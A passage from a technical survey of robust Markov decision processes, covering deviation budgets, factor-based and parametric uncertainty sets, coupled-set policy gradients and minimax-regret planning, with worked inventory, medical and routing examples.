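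Other recent methods avoid choosing a radius by starting from a list of candidate models. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) builds the set from mixtures of candidates, for example one for each possible demand regime. The more the candidates differ, the larger the set. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) starts with every known type of threat at each location and removes those that observations make implausible. With either method, a short list can make the set small, but the planner has little protection if the true model is unlike any on the list.

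## Can pessimism be reduced by limiting how many transitions go wrong?

Better data and better-shaped regions narrow the range of each transition probability. A planner can also set a limit, or budget, on how many probabilities may go wrong at once.

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed this idea for one-off decisions in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). Suppose a builder needs ten parts that should cost 10 each but could cost up to 12. The builder must set aside 120 to guard against every price rise, but only 106 to guard against any three full rises. With 106, the builder runs short only if the rises total more than 6. The number of full rises guarded against, called the budget, can range from zero, which relies entirely on the estimates, to ten, which covers the full worst case.

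Mannor and colleagues brought this idea to MDPs in their "lightning does not strike twice" model. They start with a rectangular set $\mathcal{U}$ around the nominal model $\hat P$ and keep only the models that differ from $\hat P$ in at most $D$ states:

$$\mathcal{U}_D=\big\{P\in\mathcal{U}:\;P(s)\ne\hat P(s)\ \text{for at most } D \text{ states } s\big\}.$$

The earlier project has ten stages, each with an estimated success probability of 0.9 that could be as low as 0.84. If at most $D$ stages can deviate from the estimate, the project's worst-case value is $0.9^{10-D}\times0.84^{D}$, which falls from 0.35 when $D$ is 0 to 0.17 when $D$ is 10. An owner with an alternative worth 0.25 continues the project if $D$ is 4, when the worst-case value is 0.265, and abandons it if $D$ is 5, when the value is 0.247.

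### When nature chooses in advance

The budget has two versions, which differ in when nature chooses the deviations. Suppose a process moves to one of two states with equal probability. Each state gives a reward of 1 normally and 0 if it deviates, and only one deviation is possible. If nature has to pick the state in advance, the worst-case expected reward is 1/2. If nature can choose after the process reaches a state, it is 0, the same as with no limit on deviations.

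The version in which nature chooses in advance is therefore less pessimistic and matches the usual robust objective. But Mannor and colleagues prove that solving it is NP-hard, because nature has to find the most damaging combination of states.

Limiting the number of deviations can make the worst case hard to compute, as a simplified form of a construction in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) shows. The example is a map with $m$ roads, each joining two towns. The process starts on a random road and normally succeeds. One deviation can divert it from that road to either of the road's towns, where it still succeeds unless the transition from that town deviates too. With a budget of $m+j$ deviations, nature can make every run fail only if some set of $j$ towns touches every road. Deciding whether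 such a set exists is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

The problem is easier if only the rewards can deviate. Nature then lowers the rewards where doing so most reduces the policy's return, and Mannor and colleagues show that the best randomised policy can be computed efficiently.

Even then, the best deterministic policy remains hard to find. Wu and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard with two stages and only one reward that may fall. The planner wants to spread the probability of ending in each final state so that no single reward matters too much. Without randomising, this is like dividing unequal weights into equal loads. For the case where one reward may fall, they give an efficient method that guarantees nearly a fifth of the best possible worst-case value. When two transitions may deviate, even deciding whether any deterministic policy has a worst-case value above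 zero is NP-hard.

### When nature chooses as events unfold

In the second version, nature decides at each stage whether to deviate, and the agent finds out afterwards. The budget now limits how many stages deviate, so a state may deviate on one visit and behave normally on the next.

The agent needs to remember only its current state and $d$, the number of deviations nature has left. Let $v_t(s,d)$ be the best worst-case return from stage $t$ onward, and let

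$$q_t(s,a,d,P)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{t+1}(s',d).$$

For $d\ge1$, Mannor and colleagues obtain the recursion

$$v_t(s,d)=\max_a\;\min\Big\{q_t(s,a,d,\hat P),\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}q_t(s,a,d-1,P)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the value if nature does not deviate at this stage and keeps its budget. The second is the value if nature uses one deviation. When $d=0$, only the first term remains. The calculation starts with a value of zero after the last stage and works backward. If rewards can also deviate, nature chooses them together with the transitions.

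A budget of 6 requires seven values for each state at each stage, one for each possible number of deviations left. This adds little computation compared with the difficulty of the first version. For processes that never end, Mannor and colleagues either limit the total number of deviations or discount later deviations as they discount later rewards.

However, the agent must be able to recognise a deviation. This is a reasonable requirement if the deviation is a storm or a market crash, but it is harder to meet if the only evidence is an unusual outcome, which can also happen by chance in the nominal model. Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* calls this requirement a significant departure from the usual setting, where the agent sees only states and actions.

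### How large should the budget be?

If stages deviate independently with known probabilities, the planner can calculate a budget that is unlikely to run out. Let $\mu$ be the expected number of deviations and let $L=\ln(1/\delta)$. Mannor and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of deviations is at most

$$\mu+\frac{L}{3}\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{18\mu}{L}}\right).$$

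With 100 stages that each deviate with probability 0.02, $\mu$ is 2. For 95% confidence, $L$ is about 3.0 and the bound is 6.6. The number of deviations is a whole number, so a budget of 6 is enough, whereas a rectangular set allows all 100 stages to deviate. The formula is slightly cautious, since the exact binomial probability of at most 5 deviations is 98.5%.

The saving grows with the number of stages. With 10,000 stages, the bound is about 235 transitions going wrong, or 2.4% of the stages, because the margin above the expected number grows only with the square root of that number.

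### The inventory experiment

Mannor and colleagues tested the second version on a shop that orders stock every day for 100 days. An item costs 5 and sells for 50, and the shop has room for 20 items. On an ordinary day, the number of customers follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of about 10. On a rush day, 20 customers come at once. Holding $n$ items costs $2n^2$, and turning away $n$ customers costs $7n^2$. Rushes occur at random and independently, and Mannor and colleagues tried three daily probabilities for them in 100,000 simulated runs.

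With a well-chosen budget, such as the expected number of rushes, the policy earned about as much as the best policy for a shopkeeper who knew how likely rushes were. Policies that ignored rushes or prepared for one every day did worse.

Constant preparation is expensive because the fully pessimistic policy fills the shop to 15 items, while the nominal policy fills it to 10, on every day except the last, when unsold stock goes to waste.

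| Stock at the start of the day | Average profit, ordinary day | Profit, rush day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 156 | −450 |
| 15 | −7 | 50 |

If rushes come on 2% of days, stocking 10 earns about 144 a day on average, and stocking 15 loses about 6. Stocking 15 is better only if rushes come on about a quarter of days or more.

A budget lets the shop take most of the ordinary profit. Suppose one rush remains in the budget and the shop can return unsold stock at cost after the last day. The recursion then gives these stock levels:

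| Days left, including today | Stock |
|---|---|
| 24 or more | 10 |
| 8 to 23 | 11 |
| 4 to 7 | 12 |
| 2 or 3 | 13 |
| 1 | 15 |

Early on, stocking extra every day would cost the shop more than the one rush that nature can still cause. Near the end, the shop stocks more because it needs the extra stock for only a few days.

This pattern is also a weakness, because the shop behaves as if a rush that has not yet come is still due. When rushes are independent, that is the gambler's fallacy. If the chance of a rush is 2% each day, the best stock level is 10 throughout, however many rushes have already happened. Once the budget runs out, the policy makes no allowance for further rushes.

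The budget that performs well may also be too small to give a strong guarantee. If the expected number of rushes is 2, more than 2 will occur in about a third of runs. Rushes can also be hard to count, because about one ordinary day in 290 brings 20 or more customers and can look like a rush. Mannor and colleagues suggest counting such days as deviations and adding one or two to the budget.

### k-rectangular sets

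A budget is useful because the agent can summarize nature's past choices in one number. *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2016) extends this idea to other uncertainty sets where a short summary of those choices is enough.

Learning the transition probabilities of some states may rule out some possibilities for the rest. An uncertainty set is $k$-rectangular if, for any group of remaining states, at most $k$ different sets of possibilities can be left, whatever the agent has learned elsewhere. An s-rectangular set has $k=1$, because learning about one state never rules out anything in another. A set that allows up to $D$ deviations has $k=D+1$, because the remaining possibilities depend only on how many deviations are left, from 0 to $D$.

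Suppose that on the skipper's original route, where the two landings need opposite winds, $p$ can be only 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Before the first landing, all three values are possible at the second. Once nature has chosen $p$ at the first, only that value is left. The set of possible values at the second landing is therefore either the full list or one of the three single values, which gives $k=4$. If the planner adds the current set to the state, nature can no longer make both landings unlikely to succeed, and the guarantee rises from the relaxation's 0.4 to the correct value of 1.

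The method multiplies the number of states by at most $k$, but $k$ can be very large. If $p$ can take any value between 0.2 and 0.8, no finite $k$ is enough. If the planner has ten candidate rectangular sets and doesn't know which is right, what the agent learns could narrow them to any of up to 1,023 combinations. Grand-Clément adds that the agent must see the transition probabilities nature chose, not just the next state, and that it is unclear how to extend the approach to problems that never end.

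### A budget for diabetes treatment

*Robust Markov Decision Processes for Medical Treatment Decisions*, by Zhang, Steimle and Denton, uses a budget to limit the changes within each row of transition probabilities, and every row can use its full budget at the same time. The uncertainty set therefore stays rectangular and the problem stays easy to solve, but transitions from many states can still go wrong together.

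Zhang and colleagues use their model to decide when patients with type 2 diabetes should start metformin, sulfonylurea or insulin. In each three-month period, a patient is in one of ten states defined by average blood sugar. They estimated the transition probabilities from the records of 337 men and 272 women, with a 99% interval for each. Moving a probability from its estimate to an end of its interval uses one unit of budget, and moving it halfway uses half a unit. The probabilities in each row must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others, which also uses budget.

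The measure of success is quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) before the first major complication or death. For women, the nominal policy gives 65.74 QALYs in the nominal model and 64.47 in the worst case. An intermediate budget gives 65.70 and 64.87, a loss of 0.04 in the nominal model and a gain of 0.40 in the worst case. For men, another intermediate budget loses 0.01 in the nominal model and gains 0.12 in the worst case. Removing the budget limit lowers QALYs in the nominal model by 0.11 for women and 0.09 for men. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues cite an estimated gain of 0.04 QALYs from giving aspirin to 45-year-old men to prevent heart attacks.

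The most cautious policy adds a second drug or starts insulin sooner. Zhang and colleagues note that specialists debate whether to start insulin early or late, so the choice of budget could affect a clinical decision.

They also drew 1,000 plausible sets of transition probabilities at random and found that even the worst was much milder than the theoretical worst case. For the nominal policy, the theoretical loss was more than a dozen times the standard deviation of the sampled results. Part of the gap arises because the theoretical worst case allows the probabilities to change every three months, while each random draw stayed fixed for the patient's whole life. A thousand draws could also miss a rare but very harmful set of probabilities, but the size of the gap suggests that the rectangular worst case remains very pessimistic for this problem.

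### Small errors and shared causes

Mannor and colleagues' formula for the budget requires the probability of each deviation, although they count it as an advantage that their method needs no probability distribution over the parameters. A planner who doesn't know those probabilities has to choose the budget by judgement.

Counting deviations also works better for rare shocks than for estimation errors. Estimates from data are almost always slightly wrong, so nearly every state counts as deviating. To handle this, Mannor and colleagues count a small change as a fraction of a deviation.

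Limiting how many transitions go wrong reduces pessimism only partly. In the earlier example with 100 states, separate 95% intervals allowed for a shortfall of 9.8 successes. If the errors are independent, roughly normal and never outside those intervals, the average error is about 0.37 of the largest deviation an interval allows. The corresponding bound gives a total budget of about 52 of these largest deviations, which reduces the allowed shortfall to 5.1. Yet the 95% interval for the total number of successes extends less than 1 on either side. The budget limits the size of the errors but not their direction, so nature can still make them all harmful.

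A shared cause is more dangerous because it can make the budget too small. Suppose that one season in ten is bad and that each of its 100 days has a 20% chance of a rush, while other seasons have none. Any given day still has a 2% chance of a rush, but the number of rushes now exceeds the budget of 6 in about 10% of seasons. The planner would need a budget of 20 for 95% confidence.

The skipper's problem shows the same danger. Suppose her nominal estimate is $p=0.5$, both landings need a west wind, and the planner allows one deviation. The guarantee is then $0.5+0.2=0.7$, but if $p$ is really 0.2, the route is worth only 0.4. If the landings need opposite winds, the same budget gives 0.7, although the route is always worth 1. Any change in the wind affects both landings, so a budget of one excludes every plausible model except the nominal one. To get both cases right, she has to describe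 how the wind links the landings, for example with a set built from shared factors.

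## Can the uncertainty set keep the links between states?

A planner who knows that one wind affects both landings can write this into the uncertainty set. She might build every transition from a few shared factors, express the probabilities as formulas in a few unknown parameters, or list complete models. She might also search a coupled set directly. Each approach loses either some of the links or the guarantee of finding the best policy in a reasonable time.

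### Building transitions from a few factors

Goyal and Grand-Clement write each row of transition probabilities as a fixed mixture of $r$ factors:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_i(s,a)\,w_i(s').$$

Each factor $w_i$ is a probability distribution over next states. The planner knows the weights $u_i(s,a)$ but not the factors. The set is r-rectangular if nature may choose each factor independently from its own set $\mathcal{W}_i$. Different states are still linked, because every row that uses a factor uses the same version of it.

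Suppose an illness takes either a mild or a severe course each month. A mild course leads to recovery with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and otherwise to continued illness. A severe course leads to continued illness with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise to death. If recovery is worth 10, illness 4 and death 0, the mild course is worth at least $0.7\times10+0.3\times4=8.2$ and the severe course at least $0.4\times4=1.6$. These two worst-case values are the same for every patient and every treatment, so a treatment that gives an 80% chance of a mild course is worth at least $0.8\times8.2+0.2\times1.6=6.88$, and one that gives a 50% chance is worth at least 4.9.

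Value iteration repeats this calculation:

$$\beta_i=\min_{w\in\mathcal{W}_i}\sum_{s'}w(s')\,v(s'),\qquad v(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_i(s,a)\,\beta_i\Big].$$

Each pass needs only $r$ minimisations, however many state-action pairs there are. Nature's problem is again an ordinary MDP, but its states are the factors. Because nature chooses the factors independently, the separate minima combine into a model in the set. Goyal and Grand-Clement prove that some deterministic stationary policy is robust, so a hospital would not have to choose treatments at random.

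As noted earlier, replacing an r-rectangular set with its sa-rectangular relaxation leaves every stationary policy's worst-case value unchanged, because the same version of each factor is worst for every row. Links between states would raise a guarantee only if they forced nature to accept a good outcome in one state to get a bad one in another, and r-rectangular sets don't contain such links. On the skipper's route, docking at the first landing and docking at the second are different next states, so they need two factors. If nature chooses the two separately, the route is worth 0.4 again.

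*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) adds that real factors, such as a patient's genes and age, usually depend on one another and may affect the probabilities nonlinearly. An r-rectangular set allows neither dependence between factors nor nonlinear effects.

Goyal and Grand-Clement tested the approach on two small problems: deciding when to repair a machine with eight stages of wear, and choosing a low, medium or high drug dose for patients in five states of health. They extracted 12 factors for the machine and eight for the patients from the nominal probabilities, and let each entry of a factor be wrong by at most $\tau$. For comparison, they built an s-rectangular set in which each transition probability could be wrong by at most $\tau$. The table shows the results for $\tau=0.09$, scaled so that the nominal policy earns 100 in the nominal model. The last two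 columns give average returns over 10,000 random models.

| Problem and set | Nominal model | Worst case in its own set | Random models, factor-like errors | Random models, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, factors | 100.0 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 97.6 |
| Machine, s-rectangular | 97.8 | 86.6 | 97.7 | 95.8 |
| Drug dose, factors | 92.9 | 36.6 | 91.3 | 73.8 |
| Drug dose, s-rectangular | 89.6 | 38.7 | 87.3 | 64.9 |

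The factor-based policies earned more than the s-rectangular policies in the nominal model and in both sets of random models. In the machine problem, however, the factor-based policy was the same as the nominal policy. The worst-case rewards are hard to compare because the two uncertainty sets differ. In the drug problem, the s-rectangular policy has the higher worst-case reward.

The links alone cannot explain the factor-based policies' advantage. The s-rectangular set also allows larger errors where they matter, because it gives each state a total allowance for error, and nature can apply all of it to the one action that a deterministic policy takes. In the machine problem, this lets nature move up to about 0.20 of the probability in a single row, compared with 0.14 under the factor set. In the drug problem, the limits are about 0.19 and 0.11.

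### Expressing probabilities through shared parameters

In a parametric MDP, each transition probability is a known formula in a few unknown parameters. For the skipper's two landings, the formulas are $p$ and $1-p$. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker use such formulas in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* to combine data from different parts of a problem.

The method first pools the records of all transitions that share a formula. It then calculates a confidence interval for each formula and keeps only the parameter values that satisfy every interval. If the intervals have a joint confidence of 99.9%, the remaining region contains the true parameters with at least that probability.

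Suppose the skipper has rarely visited the first landing, so her records put its success probability $p$ between 0.2 and 0.8. She knows the second landing better and puts its success probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Since the second probability is $1-p$, her records there also narrow $p$ to between 0.4 and 0.6. A rectangular method that uses the original intervals guarantees $0.2+0.4=0.6$ for the route. With the narrower range for $p$, it guarantees $0.4+0.4=0.8$.

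The route is still worth exactly 1, but a rectangular method lets nature use a different $p$ at each landing. To remove this last error, the planner would have to solve the coupled problem, which is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore offer three rectangular sets that contain the coupled one:

- **Parameter box.** The planner finds the lowest and highest value of each parameter in the region, then calculates each formula's range as if the parameters could vary independently.
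- **Refined intervals.** She finds the lowest and highest value of each formula over the region itself. This keeps the links between parameters within a formula.
- **Separate parameter choices.** Nature picks a point in the region for each state-action pair. This also keeps the links between the different outcomes of one action.

The last set is contained in the refined intervals, which are contained in both the original intervals and the parameter box. The box can allow values that the original intervals rule out. If the data show that two parameters average exactly 0.5 but give no other information about them, each could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the box lets their average be anywhere from 0 to 1.

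The region has flat sides if the formulas are linear. If the formulas multiply parameters together, Schnitzer and colleagues enclose each product with linear inequalities. For example, if $x$ and $y$ are between 0 and 1, their product is at least 0 and at least $x+y-1$, and at most $x$ and at most $y$. These inequalities make the region somewhat larger but keep the guarantee valid.

To compare the sets on equal data, Schnitzer and colleagues simulated 100,000 runs of each test problem with random actions. They then calculated the worst and best values each set allowed for the true model's optimal policy. The baseline also pools records with identical formulas, so the differences between the sets come from combining different formulas.

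| Problem | Original intervals | Parameter box | Refined intervals | Separate parameter choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting Game (50) | 14.4 to 65.3 (3 s) | 25.8 to 28.7 (6 s) | 25.8 to 28.7 (8 s) | 25.8 to 28.7 (2 s) |
| Mars Rover (50, 50) | 0 to 0.797 (92 s) | 0.177 to 0.833 (137 s) | 0.488 to 0.515 (115 s) | Over 2 hours |
| Aircraft (200, 40) | 0.628 to 0.920 (688 s) | 0.550 to 0.928 (878 s) | 0.754 to 0.850 (883 s) | 0.769 to 0.838 (4,464 s) |
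| Parallel Betting (20) | 13 to 110 (21 s) | 25.4 to 31.7 (666 s) | Over 2 hours | Over 2 hours |

In the Betting Game, a player starts with 10 coins and bets for 50 rounds. The problem has 2,613 distinct formulas but only two unknown parameters, so thousands of loose intervals together determine the parameters quite precisely. Refined intervals and separate parameter choices give the same answer here because every bet has only two outcomes, so the probability of one determines the probability of the other.

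In the Mars Rover problem, a rover has to reach a target while keeping in contact with its controller over unreliable channels. With the original intervals, the planner cannot rule out that the rover is certain to fail, but the refined intervals put its chance of success at about one half and take only 23 seconds longer. However, the planner must solve two optimisation problems for every formula to refine the intervals, and Parallel Betting has 185,209 formulas.

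All the sets in the table are rectangular, so the improvement comes from using the links to learn more from the data. It doesn't measure how much rectangularity still lowers the guarantee, but the table gives an upper bound on that reduction. The policy's worst-case value over the coupled set must lie within the range for any rectangular set that contains it. Keeping the links when choosing the worst case could therefore raise the guarantee for this policy by at most 0.027 in Mars Rover and at most 2.9 coins in the Betting Game.

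A planner doesn't know the true model's optimal policy, so Schnitzer and colleagues also let agents learn from their own data and compute robust policies. On these smaller problems, separate parameter choices reached the same guarantee with as few as a tenth of the runs that the original intervals needed.

### Listing complete models

A finite list of complete models keeps every link between states, because nature has to pick one model and use it in every state. The planner needs no formulas for the links, and policies are easy to evaluate.

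Suppose a courier starts at depot A or depot B with equal probability. At a depot, she can stop and earn nothing, or drive on. In model 1, the road from A leads to a customer who pays 4. The road from B has a toll of 5 and leads to A, where she chooses again. In model 2, the depots swap roles.

If she always drives, she earns 4 from one depot and $-5+4=-1$ from the other, an average of 1.5 in both models. The robust Bellman equation misses this average because it takes the worst road from each depot separately, which combines the two toll roads into a loop where she keeps paying 5 and never reaches the customer. The resulting policy is to stop at once, which earns 0.

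Finding a good stationary policy without the Bellman equation is NP-hard, as explained earlier. A list of models can also leave gaps between them. Trying every combination of ten values for each of six unknown parameters takes a million models.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* builds its uncertainty sets by mixing models from a list, but it loses the links between states because nature may use different weights in each state. If nature may use every mixture, the set is the smallest convex s-rectangular set that contains the list. Nature could then use model 2 at depot A and model 1 at depot B, which brings back the toll loop. In return, the method handles problems with infinitely many states and needs only samples from each model. Halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

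### Searching a coupled set directly

Policy-gradient methods improve a policy by making small changes to its action probabilities. A robust version uses an inner loop to search for the model in which the current policy does worst, and an outer loop to change the policy to do better in that model. Both loops can run on a coupled set, but either may fail to find its optimum.

The courier's problem shows why improving a policy in small steps can fail, as an earlier section noted. Suppose the search starts with never driving, which earns 0 in both models. If she instead drives from each depot with probability 0.1, she earns 0.4 on average from the depot without the toll and $0.1\times(-5+0.4)=-0.46$ from the depot with it. Her overall average falls to −0.03 in both models. Driving more often from only one depot is worse, because that may be the depot with the toll. Every small change lowers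 the worst-case value, so the search stays at 0 and never reaches the policy worth 1.5.

Kitamura and colleagues give two conditions, each of which rules out such traps if the process can start in any state. The first is that each policy has only one worst-case model, meaning one set of transition probabilities. The second is that one of each policy's worst-case models makes every action at least as bad as the others do. The courier's problem meets neither condition. When she never drives, both models are equally bad for her, but the depot she should drive from differs between them.

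Kitamura and colleagues show that sa-rectangular and r-rectangular sets satisfy the second condition. Whether gradient methods always succeed on s-rectangular sets is still open. Even where the theorem applies, the guaranteed error shrinks only as the inverse fourth root of the number of updates. The bound on the number of updates needed also contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{18}$ for a discount factor of 0.9, so it is of little use for estimating practical running times.

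Kitamura and colleagues show that, for a convex coupled set, the worst-case model becomes unique if the search for it includes a large enough penalty on squared distance from the nominal model. However, the penalized value is no longer the policy's worst-case value, and a large penalty may keep the selected model close to the nominal model.

The inner loop is also difficult because evaluating a policy over a general coupled set is NP-hard. Wang and Si describe policy-gradient algorithms by Li, Kuhn and Sutter that can find the true worst case but require significant computation. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda, 2026) describes some methods for coupled sets that update nature's model with Langevin dynamics, adding random noise to each step to help the search leave a poor local solution. It also mentions a Frank–Wolfe method,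 which repeatedly moves toward the model that is worst under a linear approximation. This method has convergence guarantees for coupled sets, but with an extra factor in the rate.

Some coupled sets make it easier to evaluate a policy. Wang and Si cite work by Kumar and coauthors on sets that limit the overall size of the errors. For one of these sets, which uses the L1 distance, evaluating a policy takes polynomial time.

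If the inner loop stops before finding the worst case, it overestimates the policy's worst-case value, while the rectangular relaxation underestimates it. The true worst-case value therefore lies between the relaxation's value and the lowest return that the search has found. If these bounds are close, rectangularity adds little conservatism for that policy, but if they are far apart, the planner can rely only on the relaxation's value as a guarantee.

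### When only the long-run average matters

Wang and Si study problems that never end, where the planner cares only about the average reward per step. Nature chooses one model and keeps it, so an agent with a memory can learn which model it faces. They prove that a policy is robust for the long-run average if its average regret per step tends to zero in every model of the set. Each model has a best achievable average, and the policy guarantees the lowest of these. The theorem doesn't require the set to be rectangular or even convex.

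Suppose the courier starts a new trip every day and the model never changes. She learns from her first drive which model is true. After that, she drives only from the good depot and earns 4 on about half of all days, an average of 2 a day. The best stationary policy, which is always to drive, averages 1.5.

If the list of models is finite, the planner can easily find this guarantee by calculating the best average in each model and taking the lowest. This is consistent with the hardness result of Kitamura and colleagues, which concerns stationary policies and discounted returns.

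The result depends on the agent being able to recover from its mistakes. Wang and Si give an example with two models in which the first action leads permanently to a reward of either 1 or 0 per step, and the action that leads to 1 in one model leads to 0 in the other. The best average is 1 in both models, but no policy can guarantee more than 0.5, because the agent has only one chance to choose. To exclude such cases, they assume that in every model the agent can travel back and forth between all the states that matter in the long run.

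Learning can also cause large losses at first. With one algorithm that Wang and Si use, total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Over a hundred times as many steps, total regret is therefore about ten times as large, and regret per step is about a tenth as large. A planner who discounts the future would care much more about the early losses.

Wang and Si reduce these losses with a policy that first acts as if the worst-case model were true. It keeps checking that model against the observed data and switches to a learning algorithm if the data contradict it. After any number of steps, the policy's total expected reward is at most a fixed amount below the guaranteed average reward multiplied by the number of steps. But the planner has to find the worst-case model first, which may be hard if the coupled set is large.

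### When the assumed link is wrong

A link shrinks the uncertainty set by excluding models, and a wrong link may exclude the true one. Suppose the skipper assumes that her landings succeed with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, but a headland shelters the second landing and the true probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3. The route is worth 0.7, but its worst-case value under her coupled set is 1. She would turn down a sure 0.8 for staying in port, while a planner who used wide separate intervals would accept it.

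The method of Schnitzer and colleagues can sometimes detect such a mistake. Suppose her records put the first probability between 0.35 and 0.45 and the second between 0.25 and 0.35. Under her assumption, the second interval puts $p$ between 0.65 and 0.75. No value of $p$ satisfies both intervals, so the parameter region is empty. If the formulas were right and the intervals had a joint confidence of 99.9%, this would happen at most 0.1% of the time, so an empty region is strong evidence against the formulas. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend going back to the original intervals, which here guarantee $0.35+0.25=0.6$.

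With less data, the check can miss the error. Suppose the intervals are 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.5. The second now means that $p$ is between 0.5 and 0.9, so values from 0.5 to 0.6 satisfy both. This small region looks precise but excludes both true probabilities. Even the refined intervals guarantee $0.5+0.4=0.9$ for a route worth 0.7. A planner should therefore be suspicious if a few records produce a very small region.

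The check also can't detect two transitions that wrongly share the same formula, because the method pools their records before calculating any intervals and so leaves only one interval for both. Suppose the skipper assumes that both landings succeed with probability $p$, but the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4. If she visits each equally often, the pooled estimate will be about 0.6. With enough data, a plan that uses only the second landing would get a guarantee of nearly 0.6, although it succeeds only 40% of the time. Going back to the pooled intervals would not help, so she needs to compare the two landings' records before combining them.

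## Does minimising worst-case regret avoid the over-caution?

The methods so far soften the worst case by changing the uncertainty set. A planner can instead keep the set and change how she scores a policy. A policy's regret in a model is the return it loses there compared with the best policy for that model:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,P)=\max_{\pi'}R(\pi',P)-R(\pi,P).$$

A minimax-regret policy makes the largest regret as small as possible:

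$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,P).$$

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, trace the criterion to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. It reverses the choice between the safe and bold policies from the earlier table:

| Policy | Regret in model A | Regret in model B | Maximum regret |
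|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Bold | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The workshop owner also changes her mind. Over the plausible ranges, running the machine returns between 7.4 and 10.1, and repairing it returns between 8.1 and 8.82. If she runs it, she loses at most $8.82-7.4=1.42$ by not repairing. If she repairs it, she loses at most $10.1-8.1=2$ by not running. She therefore runs it. If she can randomise, running it with probability 58% cuts her maximum regret to 0.83.

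The worst-case rule used only the lower end of each range. Regret also uses the upper end, so it counts in an action's favour that it might turn out much better than expected. But the choice still depends on the extremes of the set. If the highest plausible survival rate for running were below about 0.84 instead of 0.9, an owner who doesn't randomise would go back to repairing.

### Models that hide the others

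Adding model C, in which every policy earns 0, made all policies tie under the worst-case rule. It doesn't change any policy's worst-case regret, because every policy does as well as the best one in C. Regret can therefore distinguish a bad policy from a model that is hard for every policy. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that worst-case value cannot do this.

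However, a policy that minimises worst-case regret can still perform badly in situations where it could easily do better. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. In some versions the agent sees which lever is correct, and earns 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. In the rest the answer is hidden, and the rewards and penalties are ten times larger. The agent can then do no better than guess, which has a regret of about 19.7. Pulling a wrong lever when the answer is visible has a regret of only 2, so a policy that ignores visible answers can have the smallest possible maximum regret.

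This happened to an agent trained mainly on the highest-regret versions. It guessed hidden levers as well as possible but failed when the correct lever was visible. To remedy this, Beukman and colleagues hold the agent's behaviour fixed in the highest-regret models, minimise the largest regret in the models it can tell apart from those, and repeat. An agent trained this way pulled the correct lever whenever it was visible.

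### Why regret is hard to compute

With a finite list of models, a computer can easily find a given policy's regret by solving each model for its best return. But finding the deterministic stationary policy with the smallest worst-case regret is NP-hard, as Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*.

The proof uses 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the task is to decide whether one assignment of truth values meets every condition in a list. A condition might be "$x$ is true or $y$ is false or $z$ is true". Each condition becomes a model, and each variable becomes a state in which the policy chooses true or false. The policy earns 1 in a model if its choices meet that model's condition. Any single condition can be met, so the best return in every model is 1. A policy with no regret therefore exists exactly when the puzzle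 has a solution.

Rectangularity makes worst-case values easy to compute, but it doesn't do the same for regret. A policy and its best rival may depend on the same uncertain probability, and both must be evaluated at the same value of it. In an example from Engelen and colleagues, an attempt fails with probability $x$, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. A policy that tries again after a failure returns $(1-x)/(1-x/4)$, and a policy that gives up returns $1-x$. The difference is zero at both ends of the range and reaches its maximum of about 0.07 near $x=0.54$. Checking only the ends, which is enough for a worst-case value, would therefore give a regret of zero for the policy that gives up.

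Engelen and colleagues prove that even checking whether a given policy's regret is below a threshold is coNP-hard for sa-rectangular sets, meaning it is at least as hard as showing that a logical formula can't be satisfied. Comparing two policies is easy when no uncertain parameter affects both, as with running and repairing.

When only the rewards are uncertain, a planner can find a worst-case policy efficiently, but Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, refers to an intractability result for minimax regret. Regan and Boutilier solve the minimax regret problem with mixed-integer programs, which are practical only for small MDPs. They also offer a faster approximation.

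The effort can be worthwhile if the planner can ask someone about the rewards. Regan and Boutilier used the regret calculation to choose yes-or-no questions about rewards that could affect the decision. In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, they found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. In a problem of allocating resources to computer servers, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the state-action pairs. Questions chosen with the worst-case policy covered 68% of the pairs and led to worse policies.

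### A recursion for regret

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, compute regret one step at a time. They study problems in which an agent pays costs until it reaches a goal. Let $c_P(s,a)$ be the expected cost of action $a$ in model $P$, and let $V^*_P(s)$ be the lowest expected total cost from state $s$. The extra cost of taking $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards is

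$$g_P(s,a)=c_P(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*_P(s')-V^*_P(s).$$

A policy's regret is the expected sum of these extra costs, so it satisfies

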